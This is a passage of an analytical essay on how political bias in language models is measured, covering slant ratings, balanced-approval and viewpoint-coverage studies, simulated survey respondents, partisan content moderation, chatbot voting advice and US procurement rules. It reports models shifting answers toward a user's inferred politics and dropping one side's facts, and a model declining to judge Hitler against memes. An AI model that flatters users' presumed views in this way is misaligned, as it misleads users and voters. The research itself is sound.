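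All of these models are now out of date, and the order changed even within 2025. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a rerun with the major models available in late summer. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, now had the strongest perceived left slant, and only Google's Gemini had no noticeable one. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models shown, and Republicans saw more of it than Democrats or independents did.

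The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. This reduced the perceived left slant, most of all among Republicans, and people rated the answers as better. On the death penalty, for example, an Alibaba model had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and said there was no consensus.

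Neutral answers also used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", so some of the improvement may have come from a cautious tone rather than better coverage of the arguments. Grading one-sided answers with only these cautious words added would show how much the tone contributed.

In the rerun, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans generally don't want a model that echoes their politics. But someone who likes an answer may also be less inclined to call it slanted, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which judgement came first. The experiment with the neutrality instruction is better evidence because the researchers changed the answers.

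### Maximum equal approval

A refusal has no slant, but few people would call it a good answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a May 2026 study led by Jonathan Stray, therefore sets the goal of equal approval from both sides, and as much of it as possible.

For a prompt x and a reply y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the average approval of people on each side of the issue. A reply is on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other reply gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The reply with maximum equal approval is

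y* = the reply in P(x) with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|.

Suppose that people on both sides rate three replies from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Side 1 | Side 2 | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues side 1's case | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B: argues both cases | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| C: declines to answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Reply C, the refusal, has no gap between the two sides' ratings, but both sides prefer B, so C isn't on the frontier. A and B are both on it, and B is chosen because it has the smaller gap. Choosing by highest average would have picked A, and choosing by smallest gap among all the replies would have picked C.

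The rule can favour equal scores over higher ones. A fourth reply that scored 0.65 and 0.80 would lose to B, even though side 1 likes it almost as much as B and side 2 likes it far more. A rule that maximises the less satisfied side's score would choose the fourth reply. When the researchers tried that rule on their data, the results hardly changed.

The PARETO dataset covers 20 issues on which Americans disagree mainly about values. Each issue has ten prompts, lightly edited from Reddit posts, that range from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick answered all 200 prompts. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced reply that condensed the two arguments into paragraphs of equal length.

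The 7,434 participants each stated a position on four issues, read one unlabelled reply on each, and rated how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". That produced 208,152 ratings. The researchers converted the answers to scores from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), with "agree" at 0.75. An average score of 0.68 means mild approval, not that 68% of people approved.

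Participants were assigned to sides by their position on each issue rather than by party, so a Republican who opposed the death penalty counted as liberal on that question. Most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions, so sorting them by party would have put many on the wrong side of at least one issue.

| Reply | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it had maximum equal approval |
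|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 of 20 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 of 20 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 of 20 |

Every issue had at least one reply that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced reply did best overall. Giving the two sides equal paragraphs didn't guarantee this result, because one side might have distrusted AI more or found its own paragraph weak.

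The winners on individual issues are less certain. About 186 people judged each kind of reply on each issue, or roughly 93 per side if the sides were equal in size. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the sides has a standard error of about 0.04, so when two kinds of reply both have small gaps, chance could easily determine which one wins. Over all 20 issues the standard error falls to about 0.01, so the averages in the table are much more reliable.

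The default replies of four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives, GPT's by the widest margin. Grok's replies looked the most neutral if judged only by the gap between the two sides' ratings, but both sides liked them less than the balanced reply, and they reached the frontier on only one issue. Grok's gap was also small only on average, and was large on some issues. Liberals preferred its replies on abortion and a universal basic income, while conservatives preferred them on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

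Each side's approval was about 0.06, or 8%, lower for the balanced reply than for an argument for its own side. The drop was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion and liberals' by 14% on moving police funds to social services, apparently because people objected to the reply including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

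Agreement that a reply "is fair" fell by no more than 2%. The researchers treat this as further evidence that balance has little downside. It also means people found a one-sided argument for their own position about as fair as a balanced reply, so a high fairness rating from one side is almost no evidence that a reply is fair.

Politically charged prompts lowered approval, particularly for the default replies. In one, a user asked whether immigration officers could arrest a neighbour who had slammed a door while speaking Spanish. A test that uses only calm survey questions will therefore probably make models look better than they are in use. But the participants were judging replies to other people's questions, and someone who had asked about the neighbour in earnest might have preferred a reply that most participants rejected.

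The default replies were also limited to about 150 words, which may have affected their lean. In a Washington Post investigation, 80% of GPT-5.5's replies contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test with fewer restrictions. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 38.0% of replies under the original conditions, 16.7% without the word limit and 9.3% without any system prompt. The figure fell to zero after the post excluded questions on which one party's usual position had less than 30% support within that party.

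People on opposing sides didn't grade those replies, so the replies don't overturn PARETO's results. The balanced replies fitted the arguments for both sides into 150 words, so a short limit doesn't force a model to take sides, though it may lead a model to leave out the second side when nobody has asked for it.

### Whether people find their own view in an answer

People can strongly approve of a reply even when it leaves out what they think. In OvertonBench, the test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which replies covered about 39% of viewpoints, participants rated representation directly. Each participant wrote down their views on three of 60 questions, rated from 1 to 5 how well the models' replies represented those views, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

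A program then grouped people who had voted alike, so the viewpoints came from participants' own agreements and not from a list that researchers or a model had written. A reply covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4, "mostly represented". The coverage score for a question is

coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found,

and a model's overall score is its average over the questions.

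This formula gives rare and common views equal weight. Suppose a reply on gun control represents only two of the six viewpoints, support for stricter laws, held by 61% of people, and a mixed position, held by about 5%. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the formula weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it, which gives 0.66.

A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.52. Seven of the eight models scored lower, so they often failed to represent even the most common view. Combining the best reply for each viewpoint from all eight models would still leave about 31% of viewpoints uncovered.

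Scores for small groups are unreliable. Each question had about 60 participants, so the score for a viewpoint held by 5% of them comes from about three people. Suppose a group's true average rating is 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Three people would average 4 or higher by chance about one time in four, while 37 people would do so less than one time in 100. One person's rating can therefore decide whether a model is counted as covering a rare view.

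The choice of questions also affects the ranking. DeepSeek V3 scored best across all 60 questions but worst on the 15 political ones, where OpenAI's o4-mini came first. An earlier version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 people and 30 questions, had also ranked o4-mini first. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the ranking is now mainly useful for showing why quoting one overall score can mislead.

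To avoid surveying people for every new model, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings from their written views and their ratings of other replies. Model rankings based on these predictions correlated at 0.88 with those based on participants' actual ratings. There was one large error on the political questions, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked second by Gemini's predictions but seventh by participants' ratings.

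### Coverage and validity

A model can raise its coverage by listing more views, whether or not anyone holds them. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity. If H is the set of views that people support and M is the set in the model's reply, then

coverage = (views in both M and H) / (views in H),

validity = (views in both M and H) / (views in M).

Suppose that people hold six views on a question. A reply that presents only three of them has a coverage of 0.5 and a validity of 1. A reply that presents all six and six invented ones has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.5. Coverage alone ranks the second reply far higher, even though half of its views are invented. Invented views can't lower coverage, because it measures only the share of people's actual views that a reply includes.

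OvertonBench partly protects against answers that include views nobody holds, since people may feel less represented when their view is one item in a long list. But its score doesn't directly penalise those extra views. Validity can penalise a model for mentioning a real view, because a survey of 60 people will miss some views that people hold.

Later researchers have kept the idea of coverage but changed who or what decides whether a view is covered. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models by rewarding them for matching a list of reference views. A language model wrote those views and people reviewed them. The researchers also had a model add more so that every situation had at least five. A program that measures sentence similarity decided which reference views a reply matched.

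On the researchers' own test, this raised a small Qwen 2.5 model's score to 46.7, from 27.2 when it was prompted for several perspectives. The higher score shows that the model's sentences match the reference list better, but not that people feel better represented, which is what OvertonBench's human ratings measure. The reward also penalises the model for repeating a view, but not for inventing one that nobody holds, as long as it differs from the others.

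*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) uses real people's responses as references but splits them into separate claims. One camp may make ten claims and another only two, so this kind of score depends more on how many arguments a model covers than on how many camps. The paper also found that models covered fewer views when they had information about the user's beliefs, an effect that tests without user information would miss.

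### Objections to approval as a standard

People can approve of a false answer. The PARETO researchers limit this problem by asking about policies, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing. They also hypothesize that each side will object to misleading arguments from the other, which would push models toward accuracy. I think this is only partly right, because people can object only to errors they notice, and neither side has a reason to object to a falsehood that both believe.

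Hall accepts that neutrality and truth can conflict. In early 2024, for example, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, and it left the user to decide. Hall argues that models should state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming, though it can be very hard to decide when a question is settled. An approval score is therefore useful only alongside a separate check on accuracy.

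All three studies used Americans, and PARETO and OvertonBench recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. PARETO's sample was mostly female and had an average age of 40, with half of the participants between 29 and 49. The researchers set quotas for liberals, moderates and conservatives, and raised the pay for conservatives, who were harder to recruit. Because PARETO averages approval within each side, a surplus of liberals wouldn't distort the comparison, but a difference between conservatives on Prolific and conservatives offline would. The definition would work in any country where researchers can identify the sides of an issue, but the scores don't show how people in other countries would judge the same replies.

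Dividing an issue into two sides hides smaller groups within each side. If 80% of one side give a reply 0.8 and the other 20% give it 0.2, the side's average is 0.68, the same average conservatives gave the balanced replies. That average doesn't show that a fifth of the side rejected the reply.

The researchers suggest choosing the sides from data, using a method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides. With two sides, that guarantee covers only groups that make up at least half the population. Covering a group of 10% would take ten sides, and a reply presenting ten positions would be long and hard to read. OvertonBench handles small groups better in principle, but needs far more participants per question to measure them well.

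Equal approval also treats a powerful side and a weak one alike, which critics of formal equality say preserves the existing order. The PARETO researchers reply that their measure gives a minority as much weight as a majority, and that people often dispute which side has more power. The first reply holds for differences in size, but the smaller side can be the more powerful one, as with the wealthy in a debate about taxing them.

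Raters may also see slant that isn't in the text. Psychologists have found that people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them. In PARETO, for example, participants strongly disliked a few of the balanced replies and complained that 45% of those were one-sided, although each gave both sides equal space.

What people have heard about AI also affects how they grade it. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in LLMs reduces persuasive abilities*, warnings about bias led both Democrats and Republicans to see more bias toward the other party. A public argument about "woke AI" could therefore shift slant scores even if no model changed.

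Hiding the models' names, as Westwood's team and PARETO did, stops a company's reputation from affecting comparisons between models. Hiding names can't remove general distrust of AI, but researchers could measure that distrust by including human-written answers with the same label. Asking both sides also helps, because a slant that Democrats and Republicans both report is hard to explain by partisanship alone.

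### What the three methods can say about viewpoint matching

Each of these studies tests something narrower than whether a model told to answer as a conservative gives the answers that conservatives give.

| Method | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Slant ratings | Which party do people think an answer favours? | Whether the answer is accurate or represents anyone's view |
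| PARETO | Do people on both sides accept the same answer? | Whether either side would have said it |
| OvertonBench | Which groups find their view in an answer? | How often a model steered toward one group would give that group's answers |

PARETO's one-sided arguments come closest to a test of steering. GPT-5.4 wrote arguments for each side on request. Graders on the conservative side rated the arguments for their side 0.74, and graders on the liberal side rated theirs 0.75. These scores give no sign that the model argued one side's case less well, even though its default replies leaned further left than any other model's. The result is encouraging for someone who wants a model to state a position on request, but it is weak evidence that the model can stand in for the people who hold that position, because people may approve of an argument that is more polished or more extreme than anything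 they would say themselves.

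## Where biased viewpoint matching does harm in use

A pollster who uses a model in place of survey respondents needs the answers those people would really give, and a voter who asks a chatbot which party to vote for needs the one that best fits their views. Approval ratings can't show whether the model meets either need. Studies of actual uses provide better evidence, but most measure the distortion without following what happens to the people it affects.

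### Simulated respondents

A silicon sample is a set of personas, simulated by a language model, that answers a survey in place of people. It costs far less than a poll, which makes it tempting for public consultations as well as market research. If the model misstates what a group wants, the client pays for a wrong answer and the group loses its say in the decision. Its members are unlikely to notice the error, because nobody surveyed them.

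Simulation can work well on some subjects. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a method, developed with the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive, for turning a model's free-text replies into ratings. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, it ranked the products about 90% as reliably as people did when they answered twice. The paper also cites a less encouraging test on the European Social Survey. When the model had no information about respondents' countries, its country averages were unrelated to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52. At that correlation, the simulation accounts for only about 27% of the variation between countries (0.52²), and it did much worse on some questions than on others.

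Errors also vary between groups within a country. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a simulation of public opinion in Singapore that was much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44 than for some other groups. The life-story personas that Kang and colleagues tested matched Republicans less closely than Democrats.

A large simulated sample can hide such errors. Suppose a model misstates a group's support for a policy by eight points. Near an even split, a random poll of n real people has a standard error of √(0.25/n), which is eight points when n is about 39 (0.25/0.08²). The simulation is then roughly as informative as 39 interviews, whether it generates 100 personas or 100,000. A report based on 10,000 personas might still quote a margin of error of one point. Clients are most tempted to simulate small groups because real surveys reach so few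 of their members, which also leaves little data to check the results against.

A model can also match how many people give each answer to each question while misrepresenting which answers the same person tends to give. Suppose half of a town wants lower taxes and half wants more spending on care. The share who want both could be anything from none to half, and a council planning its budget needs to know that share. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measured, on two surveys, how well simulated respondents covered the combinations of answers that real people give. No model covered them as well as a fresh sample of people did. In the main tests, all the models did worse than a crude baseline that drew each answer separately, as if opinions on different questions were unrelated.

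That baseline puts the models at a disadvantage because it depends on knowing how common each answer is. The models beat it once their answers were adjusted to the real rates, so they capture some of the pattern in which opinions go together. They still did worse than a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that reproduces the correlations between answers. The excessive party loyalty that Bang and colleagues found would produce this kind of failure.

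Real survey answers may help a model more than better descriptions of people. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) found that leading models improved substantially when they received real answers from the same survey. That favours using a model to extend a poll over using it to replace one. The errors are well documented, but these comparisons don't trace a bad decision to a simulated poll, so harm to the misrepresented groups is plausible but has not been shown.

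### Assistants that know the user's politics

An assistant can infer a user's politics from the user's identity or from their stated opinions. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two. They had GPT-4.1 write 450 policy questions and, for each, a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, a higher minimum wage raises low-paid workers' earnings by 20%, but 12% of small businesses move away.

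Thirteen models commented on each item under four conditions. They received no information about the user, a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion that didn't reveal the user's identity, or both the description and the opinion. The nine political types came from a Pew study and ranged from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three model graders scored each comment from −10 (left) to 10 (right). The researchers then subtracted the same model's score on that item with no user information from each score.

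All 13 models moved toward the politics they associated with the user's type, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The gap between the strongest pulls to the right and to the left was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 but only 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2. Models that moved more with the user's type tended to move less toward the user's stated opinions (rank correlation −0.76). The user's type moved Llama 3.3 70B by only 4.6 points, but its gap between right-wing and left-wing opinions was 10.3. Kimi moved against the user's stated opinion, with a gap of −5.2. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have passed some of the models most prone to stereotyping users.

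Combining the two signals moved the models by 3.8 to 7.1 points on average, well below the sum of the separate shifts (6.6 to 10.5). When the user's identity and argument conflicted, identity sometimes had the stronger effect. After a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-wing position, Kimi's comment moved 6.9 points to the right. This particularly harms users whose views differ from their group's, because the model responds to the stereotype instead of what they just said.

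The graders also found that 9% of the comments left out one side's facts when the model had no information about the user, compared with 20% when it was given the user's identity, 28% when it was given an opinion and 39% when it was given both. Giving the assistant its own political persona didn't protect against such shifts. In the five models tested this way, the persona changed the model's starting position but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user could move it.

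The direction of the results is more certain than their exact size. Three volunteers from the researchers' laboratory rated 100 of the comments, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the graders' scores, which means the scores account for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. This was a hard test because all 100 comments came from the condition on which the graders agreed least. But two of the graders, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma 4 31B, were also among the models tested, so they partly graded themselves.

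The prompts may also have encouraged tailoring. They asked for an opinion, told the model it was writing for a particular user, and gave a profile of the user's group. The profile of Faith and Flag Conservatives stated that 97% were Republicans or leaned Republican. Fu and colleagues think the shifts could be larger in real use, where a model can adapt over many turns.

A test on real accounts found much smaller shifts. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 American ChatGPT users just before the midterm elections. Each user asked the same questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two language models from different companies rated the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to 3 (favours Republicans), without being told which had used memory.

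Memory moved answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or somewhat under a tenth of a point on that scale. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, with no substantial change in tone or sources. These results are preliminary, and the study covers one product in five states. They establish that personalised slant reaches ordinary users who haven't asked for it, but not that it harms them. A shift this small would be very hard for any one user to notice.

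### Decisions about hate speech and false claims

When a platform uses a model to moderate posts, the model's political lean can determine whose posts and abuse get removed. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested whether giving a model a persona changes these decisions. They had six open models, all since replaced, answer the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people. For each model, they kept 400 of the most politically extreme personas and had the model classify posts or memes as each one.

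Assigning personas hardly changed overall accuracy. Qwen 2.5 32B classified 80.8% of general posts correctly without a persona and 81.3% on average with one. But the share of posts flagged as hateful varied by persona. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 36.7% of posts hateful when playing libertarian-left personas and 31.5% when playing authoritarian-right ones.

The personas differed much more on posts about political groups. This test used 688 Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled as hateful toward groups such as liberals or Republicans. The table gives the percentage of these posts that two of the models identified as hateful.

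| Target of the post | Llama 8B, left persona | Llama 8B, right persona | Llama 70B, left persona | Llama 70B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 51.0 |
| Left-wingers | 60.5 | 42.0 | 61.2 | 41.4 |
| Right-wingers | 56.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 75.9 |
| Republicans | 51.2 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 68.0 |

With left-wing personas, the smaller model caught more hate speech of every kind. The larger model was more likely to flag hate speech aimed at its persona's own side. Its odds of flagging a hateful post were 2.2 times as high with a left-wing persona as with a right-wing one when the post targeted liberals, but only 0.54 times as high when it targeted right-wingers. Qwen 2.5 32B showed the same reversal, so more capable models may moderate in a more partisan way.

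A platform that checked only the total share of posts caught could miss the gaps between personas. With equal numbers of posts about liberals and right-wingers, the larger Llama would catch 66% with left-wing personas and 63% with right-wing ones, even though the personas differ by 19 points on one kind of post and 13 on the other.

The effect depends heavily on the task. When the larger Llama judged general hate speech, agreement (kappa) was 0.88 between personas from the same corner of the political map and 0.84 between personas from different corners. On the political posts, agreement was 0.58 and 0.41. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), an earlier study of hateful memes by three of the same researchers, found little connection between a persona's politics and its decisions. Debevc and colleagues likewise found that the group under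 attack mattered more than the persona.

This is strong evidence that a political instruction can bias moderation of political abuse, at least in these models. It is weaker evidence about what happens on platforms, which have little reason to give a moderator an extreme persona. Every post in the political test was hateful, so the results also can't show whether the personas would remove legitimate criticism of their own side.

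There is much less evidence about false claims. In *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025), groups of four model agents, each playing a Democrat or a Republican, discussed whether political news items were true. They judged fewer items correctly after the discussion than before. The models included the long-outdated GPT-3.5, and a platform is unlikely to check facts by having partisan agents debate. The result is a reason to test such systems, but it doesn't show that biased fact-checking has misled readers.

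### Information for voters

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. A slanted answer could keep these voters from making an informed choice and take votes from a party that would otherwise have won them.

The largest recent test of election-related writing found no favoured party. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) put each of 107 proposals from Swedish politics, such as adopting the euro, into 77 IssueBench templates translated into Swedish, again in neutral, positive and negative forms. This gave 148,302 prompts across six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the replies, and the researchers converted the labels to a scale from −2 (wholly against the proposal) to 2 (wholly in favour).

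GPT's replies to neutral prompts were mostly balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles to one another. Grok 4.3 differed most on migration, crime and gender.

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| Deport foreigners immediately, even for minor offences | 1.43 | 0.63 |
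| Allow prison sentences for children | 1.40 | 0.63 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |

Part of this difference may not be political. Grok wrote wholly supportive texts at least half the time on 50 proposals, more than any other model, so it may tend to argue for whatever proposal it receives. Some of the prompts labelled neutral encourage this. For example, one asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. But such a tendency can't explain why Grok argued against a third legal gender when the other models mostly argued for one. DeepSeek was also often wholly supportive, yet its positions stayed close to those of the other models.

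The comparison with parties is weaker. The Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The method also makes these differences hard to interpret. Parties could score only −2, −1, 1 or 2 on a proposal, so a model that was neutral on everything would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The published distances all fall within that range, between 1.45 and 1.92. A neutral model would also be closest to whichever party gave the strongest answers least often, whatever that party believed.

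Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) goes a little far in placing the models near the middle of Swedish politics, because writing a balanced essay is not the same as holding a centrist position. The researchers also had not finished checking Gemini's labels against human ones, and they didn't test conversations in which a model knows the user's history.

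Chatbots did much worse when a regulator asked them which party to vote for. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides. The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the shares as about 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

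Some parties, including the Christian Democratic CDA, almost never came first in the voting advice, even when the user's stated views matched theirs exactly. This is the most direct evidence of a failed match in use, because the voter gets a wrong answer to the question they asked. Much of the harm falls on smaller and more moderate parties. The regulator didn't measure how many people followed the advice.

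Later tests suggest similar problems elsewhere. The same regulator tested five chatbots before the 2026 Dutch municipal elections, and fewer than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party, according to Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a second-hand account on a software company's blog. The Dutch government told parliament that AI voting aids remain unreliable even with very strict instructions (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Before Hungary's 2026 election, the campaign group Liberties gave ChatGPT and Gemini fictional voter profiles. GMX reported that both often recommended the wrong party and that some of the parties they suggested weren't standing.

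Some chatbots may now make outright recommendations less often. In the Princeton audit, only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained one. Catalan News reported in *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) that chatbots mostly avoided naming a party, though Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference. But McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates before the American midterms. Refusing to name a party avoids the most obvious error, but an answer can still be slanted in what it emphasises.

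### Whether slanted answers change minds

A slanted answer can affect an election only if it changes what people think and the change lasts until they vote. Bruinsma and colleagues cite two experiments on the first step, by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) and Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026). In both, people wrote with an AI assistant built to favour one side of an issue, and their attitudes moved toward that side. The experiments are good evidence that slanted help with writing can influence people, but not that a shift as small as the one in the Princeton audit would.

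A model also persuades people less when they think it is biased, according to the experiment in *Perceived political bias in LLMs reduces persuasive abilities*. An openly partisan chatbot may therefore have less influence per conversation than one that sounds balanced but leaves out a few of one side's facts.

How long the effect lasts matters as much as its size. A change of mind that fades within days could affect only the votes of people who consult a chatbot shortly before voting, while a lasting one could build up over months of use. Researchers can't distinguish the two by measuring attitudes only at the end of a session. They would need to question the same people again weeks later and compare them with people who had received balanced answers.

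Even a lasting effect could be small across a whole electorate. If 13% of voters consult a chatbot and a slant wins over 2% of them for one party, that party gains about a quarter of a percentage point (0.13 × 0.02), enough to decide only a very close race. A slant toward each user's existing party would change even fewer votes, because most users would have voted that way anyway. The more likely harm is that people on both sides see less of the other side's arguments.

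## What procurement rules and laws require

US federal rules on political bias in language models mostly set conditions for selling models to the government. They bind the agencies that buy models and the companies that supply them, but not a private pollster or newspaper. The European Union also regulates some private uses. Neither set of rules explicitly requires anyone to check whether a model told to speak for a group answers as the group's members would.

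### The two federal principles

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), also known as memo M-26-04, explains how to apply them. Russell Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending.

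The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable evidence is incomplete or conflicting.

The second principle is ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The Executive Order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of a dogma, as Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Vought's version of the principle omits this example.

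The word "intentionally" narrows the ban on developers considerably. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models solely to prefer true statements, and most still favoured left-leaning ones. A developer who produced such a model by accident would arguably not have broken this part of the rule. A buyer could still object that the model isn't a neutral tool.

### What buyers must ask for

Federal agencies must ask the vendor for four things in every solicitation for a language model: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card, which summarises details such as training, known risks and test scores; guidance for users; and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. A general inbox is enough for these reports.

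None of the four has to contain a test for political bias. Anthropic's system cards include its even-handedness scores, but a card that covered only coding and mathematics would apparently also meet the minimum.

Agencies may ask for more information if the planned use calls for it. They can request the results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations, and Vought suggests pairs of prompts on political topics as one method. They can also request scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, the model's system prompts, details of its content filters, and any changes a reseller has made. Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Public-facing models may need extra documents, while neutrality matters less for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

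The contract terms apply to solicitations issued after 11 December 2025. Agencies should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, and do so before extending a contract at the latest. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. *Acquisition Instruction 26-02* puts the memo into effect at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

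Vought advises agencies to make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. One biased answer would therefore not normally end a contract. If an agency terminates for noncompliance, the Executive Order makes the vendor liable for the cost of removing the model.

Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's analysis, calls the guidance relatively limited because it bans no particular model and only requires vendors to supply information. That is a fair description of the minimum requirements, though individual agencies can go further. The memo also doesn't cover national security systems, AI that contractors use incidentally, or models under free open-source licences. It still encourages agencies to apply the principles to national security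 systems and to check open-source models themselves.

### Who runs the tests

The Department of Energy's letter to its contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (8 May 2026), contains a clause on bias testing. For the contracts it covers, the clause requires contractors to test for systematic ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using paired and ambiguous prompts where feasible. Contractors must also check every year that the system still complies, and give the government a summary on request.

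Under the clause, the contractor tests its own product. The accompanying letter mentions independent testing, but the clause doesn't assign it to anyone. It is also unclear who writes the questions, because the clause calls for "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". A contractor that wrote the suite could choose questions its model does well on, and an official who only approved the suite might not notice what was missing.

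The letter's remedies are more detailed than those in Vought's memo. After a notice of noncompliance, the contractor has a fixed period to carry out a corrective plan at its own expense. If it fails, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. The letter covers only purchases in which AI is a predominant function. It also excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

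The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, put its AI clause into effect on 19 October 2026. It did so through a class deviation, which lets it depart from its own regulations before formal rulemaking. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) reported that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared since the June draft, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. The clause instead requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity".

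The clause lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The government can suspend the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's share of the removal costs can't exceed 25% of the affected order.

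According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the government can run its benchmarks on the system as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. This is better than testing a bare model, because a system prompt can change how even-handed the answers are. Contractors must also make reasonable efforts to give agencies access to a replacement model while the old one is still running, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. An agency could then repeat its bias tests before switching.

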